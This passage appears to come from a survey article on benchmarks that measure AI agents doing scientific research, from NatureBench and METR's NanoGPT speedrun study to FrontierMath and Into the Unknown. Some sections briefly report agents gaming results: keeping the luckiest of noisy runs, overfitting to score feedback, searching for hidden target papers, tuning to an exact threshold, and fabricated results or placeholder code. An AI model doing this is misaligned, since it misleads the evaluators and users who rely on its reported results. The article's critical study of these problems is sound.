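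Wang and colleagues also examined how ten of the agents succeeded or failed. Of these agents' 900 runs, 32.2% matched the paper and passed the validity check. In 45.5% of these successes, the agent recast the scientific problem as ordinary supervised prediction, training a model on examples with known answers and applying it to new cases. Another 37.2% came from tuning, standard engineering, and larger or pretrained models. Only 8.3% came from an alternative method based on reasoning about the science, and 9.0% from a method close to the paper's own.

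*NatureBench* presents this as evidence that agents adapt familiar methods and seldom invent scientific ones. That is a fair description of the agents' behavior, but the choice of papers made this behavior likely. Every paper had to contain a machine-learning problem with a numerical score, and most of the tasks involve prediction or classification. A scientist who wanted the best score in four hours might also start with supervised prediction. The failures are more informative. Among unsuccessful runs, 45.1% failed mainly because the agent chose the wrong method and 24.4% because it ran out of time or computing power. Few failed because the agent misunderstood the task.

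### Fifty points for equalling the paper

A single number captures only part of most studies. *ResearchClawBench* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tests agents on writing a full research report, which a grader compares with a paper hidden from the agent. The 40 tasks cover ten fields, from astronomy to neuroscience. The agent receives a research question, related papers and data, and has to design and run the analysis, draw the figures and explain the findings.

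Experts turned each hidden paper into a rubric, a list of items that a good report should contain, weighted by importance. In one astronomy task, the agent uses measurements of black holes to limit the possible properties of a hypothetical particle. Reading and summarising the measurements correctly has a weight of 0.20, and finding which particle masses they exclude has a weight of 0.30.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 grades the report against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means the evidence is as good as the paper's and higher scores mean stronger results or better explanations. An agent that matched the paper on the two astronomy items and did nothing else would score 0.5 × 50 = 25.

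No system averaged that much. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest average, 21.5, when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. In a simple common harness, Opus 4.7 scored 20.7. Choosing the best of seventeen models separately for each task raised the average only to 26.5. Spending more time or money made little difference.

The reports looked better than they were. Most systems scored above 70 for professionalism, but those scores had little relation to their rubric scores. On a task about measuring the reliability of a quantum computer, the best agent found the main trend, which is that reliability falls as the computation gets longer. But it left out the error model and most of the checks that the paper used to support its conclusion, and scored 27.45.

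A rubric like this can reward imitation of the paper. Xu and colleagues don't treat the paper as the only right answer, and they want agents to be able to improve on it. But they took the rubric items from its figures and findings, and their analysis counts an agent's choice of a different protocol or baseline as an error. Some of those choices were surely mistakes, but others may have been reasonable alternatives that the rubric didn't cover. SWE-bench's hidden tests had a similar problem when they rejected working code that used a different function name.

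GPT-5's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro tripled once the instructions included previously unstated requirements. Telling agents which analyses the rubric expects would test whether the same happens here. It would also help to have scientists who haven't read the paper attempt the tasks, because they would probably score below 50 too. Without those comparisons, a score of 21.5 doesn't mean that an agent does 43% of what a scientist would do.

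Some tasks also look unfair. In one, the stated goal is to build a catalogue of simulated black-hole mergers, but the data files contain only synthetic numbers that imitate the error measurements in the original paper, so no agent could build the catalogue from them. If the rubric requires more than an analysis of the errors, part of the low score is due to flawed task design.

### Grading claims without an answer key

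*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades how well an agent supports its own claims, to avoid rewarding imitation. The researchers made 40 "blind" tasks from studies published between 2018 and 2024, mostly in *Nature Communications*. An agent sees a neutral research goal, the data and an explanation of the variables, but not the study's conclusions, expected values or methods. It has to decide what is worth claiming. The researchers first checked that they could derive at least two of each study's main results from the data provided.

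A grading model, GLM-5.1, judges each claim on 29 items in six groups and gives full, half or no credit for each item. The final score depends mainly on the agent's two best claims, whose quality scores are S₁ and S₂:

score = 0.6 S₁ + 0.2 S₂ + bonuses − penalty

An agent can earn up to 10 bonus points for making several adequate claims and up to 10 more for finding the original study's results. It can lose up to 10 points for making claims that its own results contradict.

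Yang and colleagues tested four coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran all of them on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents scored between 58.4 and 60.3, with no significant differences between them. About 15 of those points came from the bonuses. The results for the six groups were much less even:

| What the grader looks for | Points available | Share earned |
|---|---|---|
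| Evidence that leads traceably from data to claim | 45 | 78–81% |
| A result that survives changes to the sample or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls that rule out other explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Confirmation on independent data | 10 | below 1% |
| Novelty | 10 | 83–87% |
| A further test that could refute the claim | 5 | 29–33% |

The agents earned about 44 of the 55 points for traceable evidence and novelty, but only about 5 of the 45 points for the other four groups. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents were limited by scientific judgement rather than coding. The agents could run an analysis and document it, but seldom tested whether their explanation was right. In one chemistry task, sharp spikes in the data look like a new physical effect, but they may be an artefact of the method used to fill in values between measurements. Comparing two such methods would help settle the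 question. The four agents scored between 50.9 and 59.9 on this task.

This is good evidence that these agents skip important checks by default, but weaker evidence that they lack the judgement to run them. A coding agent can easily write a program that reruns an analysis on shuffled data as a control. If it did so whenever someone asked for controls, users could fix much of the problem with better instructions. Giving agents the 29 items in advance would show how much of the problem instructions can fix.

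The near-zero result for independent data is also partly due to the benchmark. Some tasks supply only one dataset with no natural way to divide it, and an agent working in a single session can't prove that it chose its criteria before seeing the validation data.

The study provides little evidence about the best models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a mid-level model, the researchers turned off its reasoning mode, and each agent attempted each task once. Yang and colleagues call the similar totals a "performance plateau", but the totals show only that changing the harness made little difference. All four agents used the same model, so the result can't show whether newer models are still improving.

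### What the models may already know

Contamination is possible here too. The papers behind these benchmarks are public, so a model may remember their methods and conclusions from training.

While checking the tasks in NatureBench, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 each paper and told it to reproduce the method. It came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers, it matched or beat the published result on 33. So having the full method doesn't guarantee success, probably because four hours and one processor are often too little to carry it out. The comparison is imperfect, because the model had to follow the paper in the first case and could choose any method in the second, but it makes it less likely that memory of the papers explains most of the matches.

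The score feedback may be a bigger problem. An agent that submits many solutions can keep the one that scores best on the test data, even if it wouldn't do best on new data. Wang and colleagues reviewed the tasks most at risk and found that frequent submissions were nearly always legitimate attempts to improve. Legitimate attempts can still overfit, though. Scoring the final solution once on a fresh test set would measure by how much.

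ResearchClawBench has more obvious leaks. Its simple harness gives models web and scholarly search, so they could look for the target paper. The data file for another astronomy task contains best-fit values copied from the paper's own tables. The low scores suggest agents gained little from these leaks, but as models improve, higher scores could reflect better searching as well as better research.

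TruthInsightBench protects better against memorised answers, since a correct conclusion earns few points without evidence. But its novelty score is vulnerable because the grader compares each claim only with literature from before the original study. A model that remembers the study's finding and supports it with the data can therefore get credit for a new discovery. The high novelty scores can't show whether the agents thought of the claims or recalled them.

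### When a model grades the research

Paying experts to judge thousands of research reports is slow and expensive, so ResearchClawBench and TruthInsightBench both use one language model as the grader instead. Yang and colleagues chose a compressed version of GLM-5.1 with reasoning switched off, which makes grading cheaper and more uniform. They have not yet compared its decisions with those of human experts. A grader that applies a rubric consistently can still make the same error every time, and repeating the grading wouldn't reveal it.

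AstaBench shows how such graders can complicate a comparison. The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, built it from more than 2,400 problems in four categories: understanding scientific literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying out a whole research project. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) gives these overall results for April 2026:

| Agent or model | Overall score |
|---|---|
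| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% |
| Asta v0 (Ai2's own agent) | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.5% |

The best score had been about 53% in August 2025, so it rose by only about five points in eight months. Ai2 reports substantial gains in coding and in whole research projects, but moderate ones in data analysis and literature. GPT-5.5 led the other new models in three of the four categories, including coding, but was weaker on whole projects, where Opus 4.7 came first.

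A Claude model grades those projects. It may give higher scores to reports written in a style like its own, though nothing in the results shows that it does. Ai2 also had to replace the previous grader after its developer withdrew it. The new grader is noticeably stricter about fabricated results and placeholder code. Ai2 regraded the earlier reports to keep the leaderboard fair, but the switch shows that changing the grader can alter a score even when the agent and its report stay the same.

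Errors accumulate over a project, as they do in long coding jobs. In 2025, the best agent on the hardest version of these tasks often completed 60–70% of the required steps, but it finished only 3% of the projects without an error. An agent with a 65% chance of success at each of eight independent steps would also complete about 3% of projects without an error.

### How much is still coding skill

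Terminal-Bench-Science uses scientific tasks that ordinary tests can check, so it doesn't need model graders. The team behind Terminal-Bench released the first version of this benchmark in August 2026, in a project led by researchers at Stanford University. Scientists proposed 920 tasks from their own work, and 70 passed review. In one, an agent classifies 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain, following experts' written instructions. In another, it proves a theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

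Scores on these tasks rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0% when the tasks were released. By late October, Snorkel AI listed GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 40.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released eight weeks before Astra, scored 22.4% and used more than three times as many tokens as Astra. Astra scored highest in the mathematical sciences (80.4%) and lowest in the physical sciences (58.8%).

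The order of the top two is uncertain. Snorkel AI gives Astra's score a margin of error of 3.2 points, calculated as if three attempts at each of the 70 tasks were 210 independent results. An agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so the true margin is larger, up to about 5.6 points. With either margin, Astra's 4.8-point lead over Opus 5.5 could be luck, but its lead over the summer's models is too large to be explained by luck.

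The choice of tasks may have exaggerated the rise. Reviewers picked tasks that were hard for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would favor a new model with different weaknesses. But the effect is probably small compared with the 38-point rise, because Claude Fable 5, which was not used to set the difficulty, scored only 21.4% and had no visible advantage over the two models that were.

It's less clear that the rise represents progress in science as distinct from coding. The aim of Terminal-Bench is for agents to take over technically demanding work so that scientists can spend more time choosing questions, forming hypotheses and interpreting results. Its tasks therefore leave out most of that judgement. As in a coding benchmark, someone has already decided what to compute and how to recognise a correct answer. The leading agents also run in Codex and Claude Code, the harnesses their makers sell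 for programming.

However, a new model can improve at one kind of research task without improving at coding or at another kind of research task. On AstaBench, Opus 4.7 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.6 at coding but 10.2 points higher on whole research projects, where it also took 54% more steps. It matched ten more papers on NatureBench, though that difference could be due to chance. On ResearchClawBench, with both models in the same simple harness, it gained less than a point.

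For the leading agents, Terminal-Bench-Science is no longer clearly harder than the coding test from the same team. Opus 5.5 scored 63.3% on the science tasks and 64.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1% and 58.2%. When the science benchmark appeared, every model tested on both it and Terminal-Bench 3.0 scored over ten points lower on the science tasks. The team plans to retire tasks that agents can reliably solve, and by October it was collecting harder ones for version 0.2.

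## Improving on existing results: the NanoGPT speedrun, FrontierCS 2 and EdgeBench

In NatureBench and ResearchClawBench, an agent tries to reach a published result that it can't see. In other research tests, the agent starts with working code and tries to beat the best human result so far. The score is a quantity such as running time, which has no fixed best value, so the test can keep measuring improvement after agents pass the human result. People also spent time reaching that result, and anyone who can put a price on that time can compare what a person and an agent achieve on the same budget.

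### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR (2026) made that comparison in July on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must use eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors and train the model to a set level of skill at predicting unseen text, but they may change its design and almost anything about how it learns. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

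In an earlier note, METR (2026) traced the ideas behind the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Techniques copied from papers or software libraries account for a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted techniques for a further 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6-fold. Inventions were behind one of the first 20 records and a third of those since January 2025. The early invention was Muon, a method of updating a model's weights that developers have since used in much larger models.

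Not long ago, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that leading reasoning models struggled to reimplement known speedrun improvements, even with detailed hints. By April 2026, four records had been credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. One agent discovered that a setting in the training program had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. METR considered none of the four ideas deep, but they were much like the ideas behind other recent records. The records don't show how much a person guided each agent, how many attempts failed or what the computing cost.

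### Pricing a 1% improvement

To control those conditions, METR ran agents itself and summarised each one's results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The measure relies on a pattern from earlier tests, in which agents make quick gains on a small budget and then slow down, while people continue at a steadier pace. Below the horizon the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is. If A(x) is the percentage improvement an agent achieves for x dollars, and people need c dollars for each 1%, the horizon is the budget at which

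c × A(x) = x

Unlike the time horizon, this measure needs no pass mark and counts the cost of experiments. It would stop working if agents' returns no longer diminished faster than people's, because the two curves would never cross. METR points out that if agents reached that point throughout AI research, it would meet many definitions of automating the field.

To estimate c, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on changes that made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record from its code and discussion, which gave 10 hours per 1%. Since the model had underestimated the hours for the six records, METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

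This price is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the scaling factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, or roughly $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%, and it reflects only the variation among the six remembered figures. The price also leaves out general thinking time. One of the two contributors estimated that he had spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them. That adds 28 hours to each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours of direct work that an average record in the interviews took. METR also leaves out people's computing costs, but this matters less because that contributor had spent only about $3,000 on computing for all 18 records.

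### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

METR gave six models one run each, starting from record 78, which trains the NanoGPT model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model usage and experiments.

Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will seem to make progress even if none of them speeds up training. METR reran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times, and the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which left both with a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The two newest did best, with GPT-5.5 making training about 1% faster (a horizon of $2,300) and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster ($3,300).

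The speedrun's maintainer reviewed ten changes by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and would have merged seven. He called one of GPT-5.5's changes the "coolest one". For that change, the agent had timed the steps of training and rewritten the code that loads the data. Opus 4.8's best idea was to give the last stage of training a larger share of the steps. One change he rejected, by GPT-5.5, stopped updating part of the network once the model came within 0.001 of the target, which would be of little use beyond this target. He described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs", meaning that they would make this program faster but be less useful for other models.

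The rejected changes accounted for a large part of the gains. METR estimates that the maintainer would accept about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. If each run cost the full $10,000, the two sides compare as follows:

| Who does the work | Speed-up for $10,000 | Cost per 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People, at METR's estimate | 4% | $2,500 |
| Opus 4.8, all confirmed gains | about 1.5% | about $6,700 |
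| Opus 4.8, mergeable gains only | about 0.9% | about $11,000 |
| GPT-5.5, all confirmed gains | about 1% | about $10,000 |
| GPT-5.5, mergeable gains only | about 0.5% | about $20,000 |

Spending the full $10,000 on either agent would not have been worth it, because most of their progress came early. Dividing an agent's horizon by the human price gives its improvement at that level of spending. Opus 4.8 had gained 1.3% after $3,300, and the rest of the budget added very little. GPT-5.5 had gained 0.9% after $2,300 and then practically stopped. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so once those run out, further spending adds little, even on a fresh run.

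To save the most money, a buyer should spend even less than $3,300 on Opus 4.8. At the horizon, the agent costs as much as a person would for the same result, so the buyer saves nothing. The saving, c × A(x) − x, is largest at a smaller budget. METR suggests this maximum "cost saving" as an alternative measure, which reflects an agent's economic value better than the horizon does but is harder to estimate.

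### How far to trust the horizons

The dollar figures depend heavily on the human price. METR recalculated them for two others:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the price tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest price GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. METR argues that the price has less effect on the size of the improvement at the crossing point. This is true between $2,500 and $10,000, where Opus 4.8's improvement goes from 1.3% to 1.4%, but at $1,000 it is only 0.12%. The confirmed speed-ups of 1% and 1.5% are therefore better evidence than the horizons calculated from them, though each speed-up comes from a single run.

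The agents started from code that people had already improved 77 times, so the easy gains were gone. This was no unfair disadvantage, because the $2,500 price for people comes from the same late period. METR also found that the human cost of a 1% speed-up hardly changed as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes. A bigger problem is that record 78 already contained improvements found by agents, which may have left fewer for METR's agents to discover. An earlier start would have been worse. When METR began from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and added a technique from record 14. The models' output showed no knowledge of the records after 78.

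The agents also spent wastefully. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's harness kept all 32 processors available the whole time. Cheaper experiments would lower the agents' cost per 1%, but METR doubts that they would raise the total speed-up, which looks small beside the human record. METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000, so even the highest horizon is little more than 1% of that. The comparison leaves out people working with agents, who might achieve more than people or agents alone.

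### The next generation of models

The Decoder pointed out that METR had not tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs with 18 models, including those three. Prime Intellect, which sells computing power, used a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds and mostly limits entrants to changing how the model learns. Each agent had eight processors and no internet access. It started from a method that needs 3,290 steps and had information that a better one existed. The best human entry needs 2,600 steps.

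| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps in its best run | Length of best run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

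The last column favours models that ran for longer, and Prime Intellect usually started three or more runs per model and continued only the most promising. The scores after 24 hours are more comparable. Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that point, so Fable 5 and Opus 5 are effectively tied. Both are at least 135 steps ahead of Opus 4.8. METR's results were therefore a poor guide to the best models within weeks of publication. An expenditure horizon for Fable 5 can't be calculated from Prime Intellect's data because Prime Intellect didn't estimate the cost of the human work.

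None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, most of them already in the literature, and the leading models did better because they experimented better. They repeated tests with borderline results, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the method, and removed changes that no longer helped. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of new ideas is a limit of the models or a result of the contest, which rewards small improvements.

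Agents had beaten a human result in this contest in May. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. That 2% improvement took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 processor-hours, split between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The human record in the August comparison was well below both figures.

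### Beating the authors' own code

The speedrun is a single problem, and an agent's success on it may not carry over to others. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, from databases to robotics. All but one start from the code released with a published paper. The part that implements the paper's main idea is deleted, and the agent is asked to write a better replacement. A judge program then runs the original code and the agent's on the same tests, whereas NatureBench compares the agent's result with the number printed in a paper.

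The agent has five hours and a limit of 3 to 100 submissions, depending on the task. After each submission, it sees a score on development tests. At the end it chooses one version, which the judge grades on tests that include cases the agent has never seen. To pass, this version must meet a threshold on every measure in every test. In one task, the agent has to speed up video generation. Its program must take at most 96% of the time that the authors' code takes and stay within narrow limits on three measures of image quality.

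Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks, and each of the other 11 models passed fewer than half. Because the top score comes from one attempt at each of 48 tasks, it has a standard error of about seven percentage points. There were 16 tasks that no model passed. The agents can't download the original code, but they may have memorized it, since some of it has been public for years. Memorization helps less here than on SWE-bench, because on a measure like the video task's running time, a perfect copy of the original code would only tie, which counts as failing.

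Pass-or-fail grading loses the information that graded credit is meant to keep. Most of the submissions that beat the authors' code on the overall score still failed because they missed at least one threshold. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra's program was faster than the original on every clip and closer on average to the ideal output, but it failed on image quality in two clips.

A pass can also hide an unusually good idea. One task concerns a method for looking up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it is. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums, a construction that disk arrays use to recover from the failure of two disks. This saved far more data than any other passing solution but still counted as one pass, and GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher overall score with a much smaller saving. Mang and colleagues noticed the idea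 only when they read the code. In its note on the speedrun, METR counted a non-obvious application from another field as a "deep" idea, and this one arguably qualifies. It's only one example, but it suggests that the shortage of ideas in the speedrun may be partly due to the speedrun itself.

The ranking also depends on the budget per run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads at very low budgets, though its costs may be underestimated, and Opus 5.5 leads at the largest. GPT-6.1 Sol passes somewhat fewer tasks than GPT-6 Astra but costs far less per run.

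### How scores change over twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed research team, measures how much an agent improves while it works. It has 134 tasks in science, software engineering, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours, tests its work locally, and can submit it to a separate judge for a score or comments. Recorded human effort averages 57.2 hours per task. Each task has its own scoring scale from 0 to 100.

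ByteDance ran five models three times on every task. These are the averages of the best scores so far:

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Every model was still improving at 12 hours, but slowly. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours and only 0.4 in the last two hours. Agents level off within a run, as they did on the speedrun, but after two hours the newer GPT-5.5 had nearly reached GPT-5.4's 12-hour score.

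The averages follow a smooth curve in the time t:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the score that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of S_max, and β determines how steep it is. ByteDance derives the curve from the idea that solving one part of a task helps with the parts next to it. Progress should then depend on both what the agent has solved and what is left, so if x is the share of S_max reached so far, x grows in proportion to x(1 − x) for each unit of log t. The curve fits very closely (R² is 0.998), and when fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicts the remaining scores to within about a point. But the data hardly favour this explanation over others, because three other S-shaped curves have typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this one. The curve also describes only the average over many tasks. On a single task,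 an agent may be stuck for hours and then improve suddenly.

An agent's best score so far can rise through luck alone, so ByteDance tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, comparing one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best of six averaged 36.1, so the agent must have used what it had learned earlier in the run. For example, when GPT-5.5 tried to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, it used the judge's scores for each part of the analysis to find the weakest part and concentrated on that. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, though only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score noticeably.

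Newer models also improve faster during a task. On 18 tasks where all the models score about 7 points at the first attempt, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained roughly eight times as many points over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). ByteDance estimates that this "learning speed" doubles about every three months. This is strong evidence against a plateau up to spring 2026, but the trend can't continue for long on the same tasks, because a model that starts at 7 points out of 100 can gain at most 93.

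## Questions without a known answer: Into the Unknown, FrontierMath and two unpublished studies

In the speedrun and FrontierCS 2, agents try to beat a published result. Some newer tests ask questions whose answers are unpublished and, in several cases, unknown. An agent can't have memorised these answers, which removes one of the problems that undermined SWE-bench. But when nobody knows the answer, the evaluator has no answer key. In mathematics, a program that checks proofs can often take its place. In most other sciences, experts have to read the work or write down in advance what a good answer must contain.

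### A research test that saturated in fourteen months

FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems, has an answer key that Epoch AI keeps private. Its hardest set, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that a model can run Python while it works. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, so nobody has to read its reasoning to grade it.

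The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at launch was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro raised the record to 13%, GPT-5.2 Pro to 31% (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro to 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems in the private set (97.6%). It then solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news article. This was fourteen months after Tier 4 launched, whereas OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, which has much easier tasks, after eighteen months.

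Part of the rise came from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, two of which are public. If correct answers to all 19 corrected or removed problems would have been marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on the original set. The corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

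Better models still account for much of the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the original 48 private problems. Even if it had also solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored at most 30 out of 41, or 73%.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped its models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest.

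### Open problems with a proof checker

Epoch AI's next test uses problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still open in August 2026. He looked for problems whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it.

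The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and it can earn credit either way, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. Every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, so a program can check the whole argument without knowing the answer in advance. The checker confirms that the model has proved or disproved exactly the stated conjecture and added no assumptions. It then replays every step on a separate system that the model can't tamper with.

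The checker can't verify that the Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra had solved ten major open problems, thezvi warned in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the Lean proofs did not necessarily prove the claimed results. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that AI had translated into Lean. The other 50 statements came from an existing library.

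Lean also makes the task harder. An earlier OpenAI proof about distances between points in the plane took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model may therefore find the right argument but run out of money while formalising it. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability.

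The first scores were very low. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and it solved five problems at least once:

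| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 (in the official score) | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (in the official score) | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved its two officially counted problems on all ten attempts, so those successes were not luck. Every solution to the other three solved problems cost more than $300, so a larger budget would probably have raised the official score. But more money did not help with most of the problems, which remained unsolved after 172 attempts. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

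Companies' announcements of solved problems usually omit such failures. According to thezvi, OpenAI said finding its ten solutions cost about $2,000, and its researcher Noam Brown said it had tried other major problems without success. Readers can't calculate a success rate unless they know how many problems it failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom call such results "a numerator without a denominator", and fixed their list of problems in advance to supply one.

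By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 open problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026)). Future models may be trained on those proofs. Epoch AI can correct for this by comparing models only on problems that were still open when the newest model's training data ended. If that data included all 17 solutions, 51 problems would be left, and no earlier model would have solved any of them. The test could then show that the new model was better than earlier models, but it could no longer rank those earlier models.

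### Why most science can't be checked this way

A proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, but readers of an empirical paper have to trust that the researchers did what they describe, that the data represent what they are supposed to represent, and that nothing else explains the result. A program can rerun the analysis but can't determine whether it was the right one to run.

Expert judgement matters in mathematics too. A proof checker such as Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but not that it is interesting or new. First Proof, a project that tests AI on mathematicians' unpublished results, therefore uses referees. Adamczewski and Bloom report that its second round needed thirty referees to grade 39 submissions from four AI systems on ten problems. The referees could consider the writing and novelty, and ask for revisions to a flawed proof, which Lean would reject. But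 the organisers would need referees again to grade each new model.

Some open problems need neither Lean nor referees because a solution, such as a graph with a particular property, is hard to find but easy to test. Epoch AI has a separate set of 50 such problems, called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Each needs its own checking program, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs might have missed correct solutions. It also estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. A model gets no credit for showing that no such solution exists, though it would in Lean.

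### Scientists set the standard in advance

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test open scientific research without an expert grading every paper. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers. To their knowledge, nobody had published these follow-ups, and each had to be worth publishing if done well. The resulting 15 tasks cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and an agent can carry out all of them on a computer.

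In about half of the tasks, the agent has to answer a question rather than improve a known number. In one, it has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. In another, it has to map the conditions under which a plasma theory stops agreeing with simulations. For these tasks, the agent must work out which experiments would answer the question before it runs them.

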